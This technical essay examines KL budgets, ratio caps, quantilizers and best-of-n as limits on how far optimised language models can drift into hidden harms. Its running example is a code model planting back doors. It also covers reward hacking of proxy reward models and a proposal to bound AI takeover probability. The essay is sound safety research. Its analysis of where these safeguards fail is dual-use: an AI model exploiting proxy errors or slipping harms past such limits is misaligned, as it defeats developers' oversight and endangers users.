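Policy-gradient training makes sampled outputs more likely when they score well. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward and under certain regularity conditions, it converges to the policy closest in KL to its starting point, among the policies it can represent that always succeed. They also fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, with no KL penalty. Methods that learned from the model's own samples reached the same accuracy with a smaller divergence than methods that learned from fixed outside answers. This result matches the theorem only loosely, because the experiments mainly measure KL(π₀‖π) and the theorem concerns KL(π‖π₀).

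### Events and single strings

In these formulas, p is the probability of the whole event, which for a developer is usually something like "the output is good enough". An easy mistake is to use the probability of one particular output, which can make the required KL divergence look prohibitively large.

If every token in a 1,000-token answer has probability one half, as in the earlier example, the whole answer has probability 10⁻³⁰¹, and using that figure for p gives a KL divergence of 693 nats. But a model about this uncertain at every token produces a comparably improbable text each time it writes 1,000 tokens, and sampling from the base policy involves no divergence. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove more generally that if a model's next-token distributions have an average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of h bits along a long sampled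 text of n tokens, the text almost always has probability of roughly 2^(−nh). Texts they sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B fitted the prediction.

The KL divergence required depends on the combined probability of all the acceptable texts. If 10²⁹⁵ different texts would solve the user's problem, each with probability 10⁻³⁰¹ under the base policy, then their combined probability p is 10⁻⁶, and always producing one of them requires a divergence of at least 13.8 nats.

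The event should be a single string only when no other output is acceptable, as when a model has to recite a passage word for word. Even then, the KL divergence required may be modest. Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had memorised an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* so well that it assigned each next token a probability of about 99% on average. At exactly 99% per token, a 1,000-token passage has probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, and reciting it every time requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the base policy.

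The developer also has to know what the training selects for. Rao and colleagues had a model attempt mathematics problems up to eight times each, with an automatic checker comparing final answers. Mathematicians then reviewed a sample of the solutions that passed. They found that 28% of the sampled solutions were wrong or badly reasoned on problems where the model passed within two attempts, and 49% on problems where the first pass took five to eight. Of the policies that always pass, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy keeps the base policy's proportions among passing solutions, so about half of its solutions to those harder problems would also be wrong or badly reasoned.

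### How much harm a KL budget allows

Now let the event be B, the back door, with base probability b. Under a KL budget D, the simpler bound rearranges to

π(B) ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/b).

In the running example, b is 10⁻⁹, so ln(1/b) is 20.7. A ratio cap of 100,000, whose logarithm is 11.5 nats, holds the probability of a back door to the developer's risk limit of 10⁻⁴. A KL budget of 11.5 nats allows a probability of (11.5 + 0.69)/20.7, or about 0.59. Solving kl(a, b) = D numerically gives 0.588, so the simpler bound is nearly exact here.

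The same 11.5 nats therefore allows back doors in up to one program in 10,000 if it limits the largest log-ratio, and in up to 59% of programs if it limits the average log-ratio. The 59% bound is tight, up to rounding, because a policy can stay within the budget while sampling from the base model's back-doored programs 59% of the time and from its other programs the rest of the time. Training might never find such a policy.

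This table gives the highest probability of a back door under each kind of limit, using the exact formula for KL:

| Size of the limit (nats) | As the logarithm of a ratio cap | As a KL budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0068 |
| 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.059 |
| 5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.27 |
| 11.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.59 |

(The simpler bound is useless for small budgets. With D = 0 the optimised policy is the base policy, yet the bound still allows a probability of 3.3%, because of the ln 2.)

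A KL budget can guarantee the developer's risk limit on its own only if it is about 0.00105 nats, roughly 11,000 times smaller than 11.5 nats. A budget that small also leaves very little room to raise the probability of the useful event G.

A safer base policy hardly helps under the KL budget either. If b were 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹, the ratio cap of 100,000 would limit the probability of a back door to 10⁻⁷, a thousand times lower than before. The KL budget of 11.5 nats would still allow a probability of 0.44, because b enters the KL bound only through its logarithm.

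### A proposal to limit an AI's impact

The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes a KL limit as a safety measure. The system mixes the token probabilities of a powerful model of unknown safety with those of a weaker model that people consider harmless. It gives the powerful model as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture's divergence from the weaker model within a set limit.

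The post's argument also covers the consequences of outputs. The AI affects the future only through its outputs, so the future is a function of the output and of randomness from the world. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between the futures that the mixture and the weaker model would bring about can't exceed the divergence between their outputs. The coin formula therefore limits the probability of an AI takeover too. B in the running example could likewise be an actual break-in instead of a program that makes one possible.

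The post also explains why one might prefer a KL limit to a limit on the number of bits an AI can send out. If a doctor asks which of two drugs to give a patient, the answer carries one bit of information, but it is far easier to communicate in a dozen tokens, which have room for much more than one bit. A KL limit avoids this problem. If the weaker model would recommend each drug half the time, an AI that always recommends the right one must diverge from it by at least ln 2 nats, or one bit, and needn't diverge more however long the answer is.

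The post acknowledges, though, that the guarantee is weak. The bound on the probability of catastrophe grows in proportion to the KL allowance, and making the weaker model safer lowers the bound only slightly. The post concludes that security measures effective against the weaker model may fail against the stronger one.

The post includes a toy experiment that measures reward rather than harm and doesn't use the mixing rule. One model learned to predict the next token in an artificial sequence, and another learned by reinforcement to earn a reward between 0 and 5. The post calculates the highest reward available at each divergence from a base policy. With the trained predictor as the base, the reward levelled off well below what reinforcement learning could achieve. With an untrained network as the base, it came close to the maximum. The trained predictor was confident in answers that had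 nothing to do with the reward, which probably made the rewarded outputs so rare that reaching them required a large divergence. At small divergences the trained predictor was the better base, but the post leaves the reason open.

A commenter objected that the KL penalty for terrible actions is too small. If the safe model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, a policy that stabs every time has a KL divergence from it of only the natural logarithm of a trillion, or 27.6 nats. If anything, the objection understates the problem, because a policy with a 1% chance of stabbing has a divergence of just 0.22 nats.

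The commenter suggested preventing fatal actions by letting the unknown model choose only from the safe model's most likely actions, taking enough of them to cover 98% of its probability. This can still allow a fatal action, even if the safe model never has more than a 1% chance of taking one. Suppose the safe model gives one fatal action a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% evenly over 990 harmless actions. The fatal action is then ten times as likely as any other, so it is among the allowed actions, and the unknown model can choose it every time. The rule excludes fatal actions only if each one is among the safe model's least likely actions.

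### Total variation and chi-squared

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns how little a KL budget may constrain an optimiser when the base policy is an imitator, but they still consider KL much better than total variation distance. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If it is at most c, a harmful event with probability b under the base policy can have a probability as high as b + c under the new policy, even when b is zero. Moving one percentage point of probability to an output adds the same amount to the distance whether the base policy produces that output constantly or never.

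Cohen and colleagues prove that if an optimiser under such a limit makes an action more likely than it was under the base policy, that action maximises expected reward. If the only way to get the maximum reward is to exploit an error in the reward function, all the added probability goes to the exploit, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of people who would never do it.

Limiting total variation is also a needlessly restrictive way to meet the developer's risk limit. Total variation would have to stay below about 10⁻⁴, so no event's probability could rise by more than about 0.01 percentage points. A KL budget of 0.00105 nats gives the same guarantee but would let an event's probability rise from 0.5 under the base policy to 0.523.

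If the chi-squared divergence is at most X, the harmful event's probability is at most b + √(b · X), according to a formula in Gerchinovitz and colleagues. In the running example, a chi-squared limit of about 10 is therefore enough to meet the developer's risk limit. A ratio cap of 100,000 keeps the chi-squared divergence below 100,000 and the KL divergence at or below 11.5 nats. The KL bound alone guarantees only that the back-door probability is at most 0.59, and the chi-squared bound alone guarantees at most 0.01, while the ratio cap guarantees at most 0.0001.

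## How much reward a divergence budget can buy

Developers usually train for a high average score, so they need to know how far a given divergence can raise that average. With a KL budget, this depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the base policy. If rewards follow a bell curve, a budget of 11.5 nats can raise the average by at most 4.8 standard deviations. For some other distributions, the same budget can raise it without limit, which is dangerous when the highest rewards come from errors in the proxy.

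### The best policy under each kind of limit

Under a ratio cap C, the best policy is the quantilizer with q = 1/C. Under a KL budget, it is the exponentially tilted distribution

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the average of e^(r/β) under the base policy, which makes the probabilities sum to one. The number β is the penalty weight from the usual training objective. If one output scores β higher than another, tilting multiplies its odds against the other by e.

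Taking logarithms shows why this policy is best. The formula rearranges to r(y) = β · ln(π_β(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z, and averaging both sides over the outputs of any policy π gives

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π_β).

The left side is the penalised objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero when π is the tilted policy and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy maximises the objective. It also has the highest average reward of any policy that diverges no further from the base. To get the most reward within a divergence budget D, a developer can therefore lower β until the tilted policy's divergence reaches D. Any other policy π with the same divergence from the base has an average reward that is lower by β · KL(π‖π_β).

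The three-output example shows how the two kinds of limit differ. As before, x, y and z have rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | x | y | z | KL (nats) | Largest ratio | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Trained policy from the example | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 12 | 0.504 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 10 | 1.10 |
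| Tilted, β = 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 2.30 | 56 | 1.40 |

The trained policy is almost optimal for its KL divergence. At 2.30 nats, the tilted policy gets more reward than the quantilizer by making z 56 times as likely as under the base policy. If all the hidden cost is on z, the tilted policy's average cost is 5.6 times the quantilizer's.

### The exact gain and an upper bound

The same identity gives the exact gain in reward. Applying it once to the tilted policy and once to the base policy, then subtracting, gives

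E_π_β[r] − E_π₀[r] = β · [KL(π_β‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π_β)].

The sum in brackets, of the KL divergences in both directions, is the Jeffreys divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves this result without assuming anything about the shape of the reward distribution. In the third row of the table, the two divergences are 0.348 and 0.218 nats. Their sum times β is 0.394, which equals the rise in average reward from 0.11 to 0.504.

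The formula involves the tilted policy, which isn't available before training. But the gain also equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the reward and the weight e^(r/β)/Z, so developers can estimate the whole reward–KL frontier (the highest average reward at each divergence) by sampling from the base model and scoring the samples.

An older result gives an upper bound instead. Call the reward sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number s,

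E_π₀[e^(s(r − μ))] ≤ e^(s²σ²/2),

where μ is the average reward under the base policy. Roughly, this means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that the gain from a KL budget D is then at most σ√(2D), a result that Mroueh and Nitsure later published together.

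The bound follows from the identity too. Dropping the last term, which is never positive, and subtracting μ from both sides leaves

gain ≤ β · D + β · ln E_π₀[e^((r − μ)/β)] ≤ β · D + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β. The right side is smallest at β = σ/√(2D), where it equals σ√(2D).

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their formula disproves the belief that reward gain scales with the square root of KL. The formula does rule out the square root as a general law, but it is consistent with Mroueh's upper bound, since the exact gain can lie below that bound. The two agree when the rewards are exactly Gaussian. The best β is then σ/√(2D) and the Jeffreys divergence is 2D, so the gain, which is their product, is σ√(2D). The gain isn't proportional to the Jeffreys divergence because β has to shrink as the budget grows.

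For other reward distributions the bound can be loose. The rewards in the three-output example lie between 0 and 2, so by Hoeffding's lemma they are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1. At 0.348 nats the bound is then 0.83, more than twice the true maximum gain of 0.394. Using the reward's standard deviation of 0.34 as σ would give 0.29, which is below the true maximum. In general, σ must be at least the standard deviation and may have to be much larger.

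### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Many papers put the KL divergence of best-of-n at

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, we rank each output by the fraction u of base-policy outputs that score below it. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output of rank u by n · uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over best-of-n's outputs gives the formula. The derivation treats u as continuous, as though every output had negligible probability.

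Beirami and colleagues show that for a model with finitely many outputs, the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely outputs and one scores higher. However large n is, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because that is the divergence of a policy that always returns the better output. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps growing with n.

The formula is accurate when best-of-n almost never draws the same output twice, as with most long answers. It gives too high a value when the best output is probable enough to appear several times among the n draws. When Beirami and colleagues asked a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already too high at around n = 20. Papers that rely on the formula therefore make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

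Even when its divergence is calculated with the formula, best-of-n gets nearly the highest average reward possible at that divergence. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats and an average reward of 0.909, while the best possible average at that divergence is 0.910. A quantilizer with the same divergence has q = 0.25 and averages only 0.877. It scales up the probability of every output in its top fraction by the same factor, whereas under best-of-n, as under the tilted policy, the factor grows smoothly with the output's reward.

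Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when best-of-n and the tilted policy coincide. For a single choice among outputs with distinct rewards, they coincide only if the reward is the logarithm of the rank u, up to shifting and rescaling. For long outputs in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones and the reward is a sum of local terms, the per-token divergence between the two policies shrinks to zero as length increases, provided that n grows exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.01 nats per token, best-of-n would need about 22,000 draws for 1,000 tokens and 490 million for 2,000. The theorem helps explain why the two policies resemble each other, but nobody could run best-of-n at that scale for long outputs.

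### Measured frontiers for two language models

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the frontier for two tasks. In one, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model summarised Reddit posts. In the other, Zephyr-7B answered prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, and the reward model scored how safe its answers were. They compared the frontier with best-of-n, for n up to 10,000, and with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), after an extensive search over training settings.

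The table gives each method's largest gain in reward within the range of divergences examined, which went up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 nats for summarisation.

| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarisation | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

(The PPO figure for summarisation comes from a noisy run. Without the two noisiest runs, it falls to 0.187.)

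The close match between best-of-n and the limit in this table is weak evidence that best-of-n is near-optimal, because the way the limit was estimated nearly guarantees a match. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated it by reweighting 10,000 samples per prompt. At the largest divergences, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring samples, and best-of-10,000 also returns the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples. The stronger evidence is that best-of-n also stayed on or near the frontier at small and medium divergences, while PPO and GRPO were well below it throughout.

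Monteiro Paes and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Part of the shortfall may also arise because PPO and GRPO have to find one set of network weights that works for all prompts, whereas best-of-n makes a fresh selection for each prompt. But once trained, the model needs to generate only one answer per prompt, while best-of-10,000 generates 10,000.

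The shortfall matters to a developer worried about hidden harms because these algorithms diverged from the base policy without gaining as much reward as that divergence allowed. They also lack best-of-n's built-in cap on the ratio of an output's new probability to its probability under the base policy.

Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce an estimated divergence above ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. The measured frontier therefore gives almost no information about outputs that the base model produces less than once in 10,000 attempts, and any brilliant answers may be among them. How much reward these rare outputs could add depends on the tail of the reward distribution.

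### How the answer depends on the tail

In the running example, the developer's risk limit allows a ratio cap of 100,000, which means sampling from the top 10⁻⁵ of the base model's outputs. Suppose the reward has one of three distributions under the base policy:

- a Gaussian, or bell curve;
- an exponential distribution, where each further standard deviation of reward makes an output e times rarer;
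- a power law, where the probability of a reward above t is t⁻³ for t of at least 1, so that doubling the reward makes it eight times rarer.

The next table gives the largest possible gain over the base policy's average, in standard deviations of the base policy's reward. The KL budget of 11.5 nats is the logarithm of the ratio cap.

| Reward under the base policy | Ratio cap of 100,000 | KL budget of 11.5 nats |
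|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Exponential | 11.5 | 14.2 |
| Power law | 79 | no limit |

For the Gaussian, the KL bound is σ√(2D). That bound doesn't apply to the exponential distribution, which isn't sub-Gaussian. Mroueh gives a second bound for tails like the exponential's, which adds a term proportional to D and equals 16.3 here.

These differences come entirely from the base policy and the reward, so, as Mroueh points out, a better training algorithm can't overcome the limit. A developer who wants a larger gain from the same budget needs a base model that produces excellent outputs more often. Changing the scale of the reward can change the number of standard deviations without making any output better, so a large figure in this table doesn't necessarily mean a large improvement in anything people care about.

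In a pass-or-fail programming task, the reward is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward distribution has no long tail. The average reward is the pass rate, which stops improving when every program passes. For these tasks, the tilted policy is the same as the policy that reaches a given pass rate with the least divergence from the base policy.

| Pass rate of the base model | Best pass rate, ratio cap of 100,000 | Best pass rate, KL budget of 11.5 nats |
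|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001 | 0.59 |

Both limits allow perfect performance on problems that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts. For problems it solves once in a billion attempts, the limits are the same as for the back door.

### When the highest rewards are errors

So far, "reward" has meant whatever score the developer optimises. The frontier is the same whether high scores reflect good outputs or mistakes by the reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL limits as a last-resort hedge that restricts how far the policy can move but doesn't repair the proxy reward.

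Tilting also magnifies errors exponentially. If the proxy overrates one output by an amount x, its odds relative to a correctly rated output rise by a factor of e^(x/β). With β = 0.1, overrating an output by one point multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

Errors of this size can remain after ordinary training of the reward model. Reward models usually learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider answers that fall into two groups, such as those written with and without a web search. If people only compare answers within a group, the data don't determine how much better one group is than the other. The reward model can then fit every comparison perfectly and still overrate a whole group by any amount.

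Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove how badly a KL limit can fail in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the proxy's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while Gaussian and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

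Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite average. Then for any target M and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above M.

The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs are worth more than t each, so they add at least about c to the average. The cost is roughly

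(c/t) · ln((c/t)/p),

where p is the base probability of a reward above t. If the tail is heavy, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost falls to zero as t rises. The developer can therefore choose c as large as they like and then make t large enough to fit the budget.

Under the power law in the table, rewards above 10,000 have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising this to 10⁻³ adds about 15 to the average reward, or 17 standard deviations, and requires a divergence of 0.020 nats. Rewards above a million add the same amount if their probability is raised to only 10⁻⁵, which requires just 0.0003 nats.

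A second theorem shows that if a quantity is light-tailed under the base policy, its average under any policy with a small enough KL divergence from the base is close to its average under the base. So if true value is light-tailed, a tiny budget keeps its average near the starting level even while the proxy reward grows without limit. Neither theorem requires the error to be independent of true value. The version for language models needs only that the reward depends on the finished text, as it normally does.

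The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might allow true value to grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed target. Once a policy is exploiting the proxy, making the exploit more extreme can raise the proxy reward more than improving its other outputs would.

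A ratio cap rules out this failure because it limits the average of a non-negative reward, however heavy its tail, just as it limits hidden cost. Best-of-n with a fixed number of draws also rules it out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the probability of a reward above t falls like e^(−t^θ), the gain from best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, for example, squaring n multiplies this bound by about four.

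When tails are light, selecting outputs with high proxy reward can keep finding better ones, but only under further assumptions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then the tilted policy's true value grows without bound as β falls to zero.

The independence assumption matters. Suppose true value follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, as the required score rises, nearly all the outputs that reach it are middling ones with large errors. Their average true value settles at 1 instead of growing. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the middling outputs the best ones need the smallest errors to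 reach the threshold, so they come to dominate.)

Kwa and colleagues then tested two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for the Llama text looked roughly Gaussian, as did Pythia's scores for random tokens, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

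Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own text, and its probability under the Llama model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. This is far from the theorem's enormous rewards for very little divergence, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

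Light tails don't guarantee that a proxy is safe to optimise, either. In earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, true performance fell as optimisation of a learned reward continued. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on true value, so whatever earns an undeserved high score also tends to make the output worse.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on a heavy-tailed proxy reward. They made the tail heavy by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a stand-in for true value. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base, while the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. Penalties that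 penalize large ratios more severely (Rényi divergences, a family that includes a close relative of chi-squared) mostly prevented the collapse.

In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model itself. Zhang and colleagues used an attack that trains a policy to raise the reward model's score when the model sees only the policy's raw tokens, without the prompt. Earlier work had found that this kind of attack can earn very high rewards with meaningless text. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a much heavier upper tail than a bell curve. The training score kept climbing, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

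## The performance a risk limit gives up

A ratio cap rules out the runaway rewards that a KL limit allows, but it also applies to excellent outputs, so a cap tight enough to prevent a harm may also prevent the best outputs. The performance lost depends on how likely the useful event is under the base policy compared with the harmful one.

### The forfeiture argument

The pessimistic argument has five steps:

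1. To produce G with probability a, a policy needs a ratio cap of at least a/g.
2. That cap guarantees only that the probability of B is at most a · b/g.
3. Under a risk limit of δ, the developer can therefore have G every time only if g is at least b/δ.
4. Superhuman outputs are rarer than b/δ under a base policy that imitates people.
5. So a developer who insists on the guarantee gives up reliable access to superhuman outputs.

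The first two steps follow because the cap limits the probability of G to C · g and the probability of B to C · b. For each percentage point of probability that the developer wants for G, the cap must allow another b/g percentage points of probability for the harm B.

Only the ratio of g to b matters here. With δ = 10⁻⁴, the base policy has to produce the useful event at least 10,000 times as often as the harmful one.

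In the running example, b is 10⁻⁹, so the risk limit allows a cap of 100,000. The table shows how much performance this cap allows on useful events of different rarity, and how much a KL budget that guarantees the same risk limit would allow.

| Base probability g | Cap needed to always produce G | Harm that cap allows | Highest π(G), ratio cap of 100,000 | Highest π(G), KL budget of 0.00105 nats |
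|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 0.11 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.0028 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.00039 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10 million | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00016 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

With the ratio cap, the developer can always get a program that the base model writes once in 100,000 attempts. If the base model writes a program once in ten million attempts, the developer can get it at most 1% of the time.

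The largest KL budget that guarantees the risk limit is 0.00105 nats. For a useful event with g = 10⁻⁵, the coin formula reaches this budget at a probability of about 0.00039. The ratio cap gives the same guarantee but allows the event roughly 2,600 times as often as the KL budget does.

A KL budget this small rules out even ordinary improvement. On a problem that the base model solves one time in ten, it allows a success rate of at most 11.4%. Solving that problem every time takes 2.30 nats, and a budget that large allows back doors in up to 13% of programs. The frontiers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured extended to about 9 nats, nearly 9,000 times the budget in the table. Developers who train with a KL penalty may well end up with safe models, but the KL bound can't show that the models are safe.

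A developer who can recognise a solution can't get around the ratio cap by running the optimised policy repeatedly, because the bound on risk grows with the number of attempts. If the policy solves the problem 1% of the time, it needs 100 attempts on average. Each attempt has a probability of up to 10⁻⁴ of containing a back door, so the program the developer finally keeps has a probability of up to 100 × 10⁻⁴, or 1%, which is again b/g.

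The acceptable risk limit can change with the use. In a product that performs a million tasks, a 1% risk per task means up to 10,000 harmful programs on average. A laboratory that wants one solution to one important problem might accept a single 1% risk, depending on the harm. The argument is therefore strongest for outputs that people need in large numbers and for harms so bad that nobody would risk them even once.

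### How rare is too rare

Whether superhuman outputs fall below b/δ depends on the model and the task, and checking it requires measuring g and b. Under a ratio cap, making the base policy ten times safer makes outputs that are ten times rarer available at the same risk. If b were 10⁻¹², the threshold would fall from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, and outputs that the base model produces once in 100 million attempts would become fully available. If b were 10⁻⁶, the threshold would rise to 10⁻², and the developer could count only on outputs that the base model already produces at least 1% of the time.

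This calculation requires numbers that developers may not have. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises the questions of where trusted base distributions come from, how to estimate their expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. If developers' estimate of b is 1,000 times too low, the true risk is 1,000 times higher than they believe.

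A threshold of 10⁻⁵ leaves a lot of room for superhuman performance. A programmer who writes ten short programs every working day for forty years writes about 100,000 programs. If the base model imitates that programmer and the proxy reward ranks programs correctly, a cap of 100,000 lets the developer get the best program of a career every time. No human works at that level, although a human could have written each program. AlphaGo's Move 37, which Google DeepMind gave a 1 in 10,000 chance, would also be within the limit as a single output.

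The outputs a risk limit could rule out are those the base policy wouldn't be expected to produce even once in 100,000 attempts. A proof of a famous conjecture might be one, if the base model has learned only from people who failed to find it. Here too, g must include every acceptable proof.

### Where the harmful outputs lie

The limit a · b/g is a worst case. To see when a policy reaches it, suppose the developer wants G every time and uses the smallest cap that permits this, 1/g. Every output in G must then become exactly 1/g times as likely, because otherwise their probabilities would not add up to one. The only policy that does this is the base policy conditioned on G, and its probability of harm is

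π₀(B | G) = b · π₀(G | B)/g,

where π₀(G | B) is the fraction of the base policy's harmful outputs that are also useful. The harm equals b/g only if this fraction is 1, meaning that every harmful output is also a useful one.

For a problem that the base model solves once in ten million attempts, the possibilities range widely:

| Back-doored programs that solve the problem | Solutions that contain a back door |
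|---|---|
| All | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| None | None |

In the third row, B and G are independent under the base policy. Back-doored programs then solve the problem as often as other programs do, so conditioning on a solution leaves the probability of a back door at b, however rare solutions are. The developer could ask for something that the base model writes once in a trillion attempts without making a back door more likely.

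The developer doesn't need harm and usefulness to be fully independent. The risk limit holds as long as a back-doored program is at most 100,000 times as likely as programs in general to solve the problem. The forfeiture argument therefore applies only if harm and usefulness are very strongly connected, or if the developer can't rule that out.

Everyday use of language models suggests how far the worst case can be from the typical one. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, pointed out that one can model a prompted language model as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would write that prompt, which makes any quantilizer guarantee very weak. If each token of a 100-token prompt has probability one half, for example, q is about 10⁻³⁰. The cap is then 10³⁰, and the bound permits the model to do almost anything. Yet a request for a bread recipe is about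 this improbable in its exact wording, and it almost never leads to harm, because nothing connects that wording with harm. For a prompt that somebody has designed to elicit harm, the worst case is much more realistic. (The other bounds avoid the problem by taking the model's distribution given the prompt as the base policy. In return, b has to be the rate of harm for that prompt.)

Distance from the base policy predicts harm poorly for the same reason. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with three outputs, each with base probability 1/3, in which the proxy reward overrates only the second. One policy moves to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a KL divergence of 0.280 nats, and produces the overrated output less often than the base policy does. Another moves to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a divergence of only 0.013 nats, but produces that output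 more often. Wahi therefore treats a bound based on distance as an upper envelope on the proxy's error, which doesn't imply that policies further away have larger errors.

A second example keeps the base policy and the true rewards fixed and changes only which outputs the proxy overrates. The base policy has five outputs and an average true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises the true reward to about 0.68, but the reward then falls towards 0.10 as n grows. When the proxy mainly overrates the most common output, which is worthless, the true reward falls as soon as n rises above 1.

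The independence reply has two limits. It concerns the base policy conditioned on G, but a developer who generates programs until one passes a test suite is conditioning on passing the tests. Back doors would have to be independent of passing the tests, and passing the tests would have to be nearly the same event as G. Reinforcement learning also may not preserve the base policy's proportions among successful programs. It can settle on one solution, and if that solution has a back door, the model will write the back door constantly.

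The reply also fails when the developer gets G only part of the time. With g = 10⁻⁷ and a cap of 100,000, G makes up at most 1% of the optimised policy's outputs. The rest are programs that score well without solving the problem, and back doors could be concentrated among them even if back doors are independent of G.

Finally, a harm this rare makes independence hard to check. With b at 10⁻⁹, the developer would need a billion programs from the base model to expect one back door, and far more to learn whether back-doored programs are unusually good at solving the problem. Testing the optimised policy itself would be easier. If 30,000 of its programs contained no back doors, the developer could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 10⁻⁴. But this test works only if reviewers can recognise a back door and the harm does no damage during testing, so the theorems are most valuable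 when either condition fails.

### Guarantees that assume nothing about the harm

A more sophisticated limit than a ratio cap can't improve the tradeoff between performance and risk unless the developer assumes something about the harm. Suppose a policy, trained by any method, produces G with probability a. The outputs in G have then become a/g times as likely on average. Take the outputs in G whose probabilities rose by the largest factors, adding them until their combined base probability is b. (This works if b is no larger than g and each output is improbable enough that the total can come very close to b.) Together, these outputs have become at least a/g times as likely, so the policy produces one of them with probability at least a · b/g.

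If the developer knows only B's base probability, B could be exactly this set. So no training method or measure of divergence can make G occur with probability a and also guarantee a risk below a · b/g for every possible harm of base probability b.

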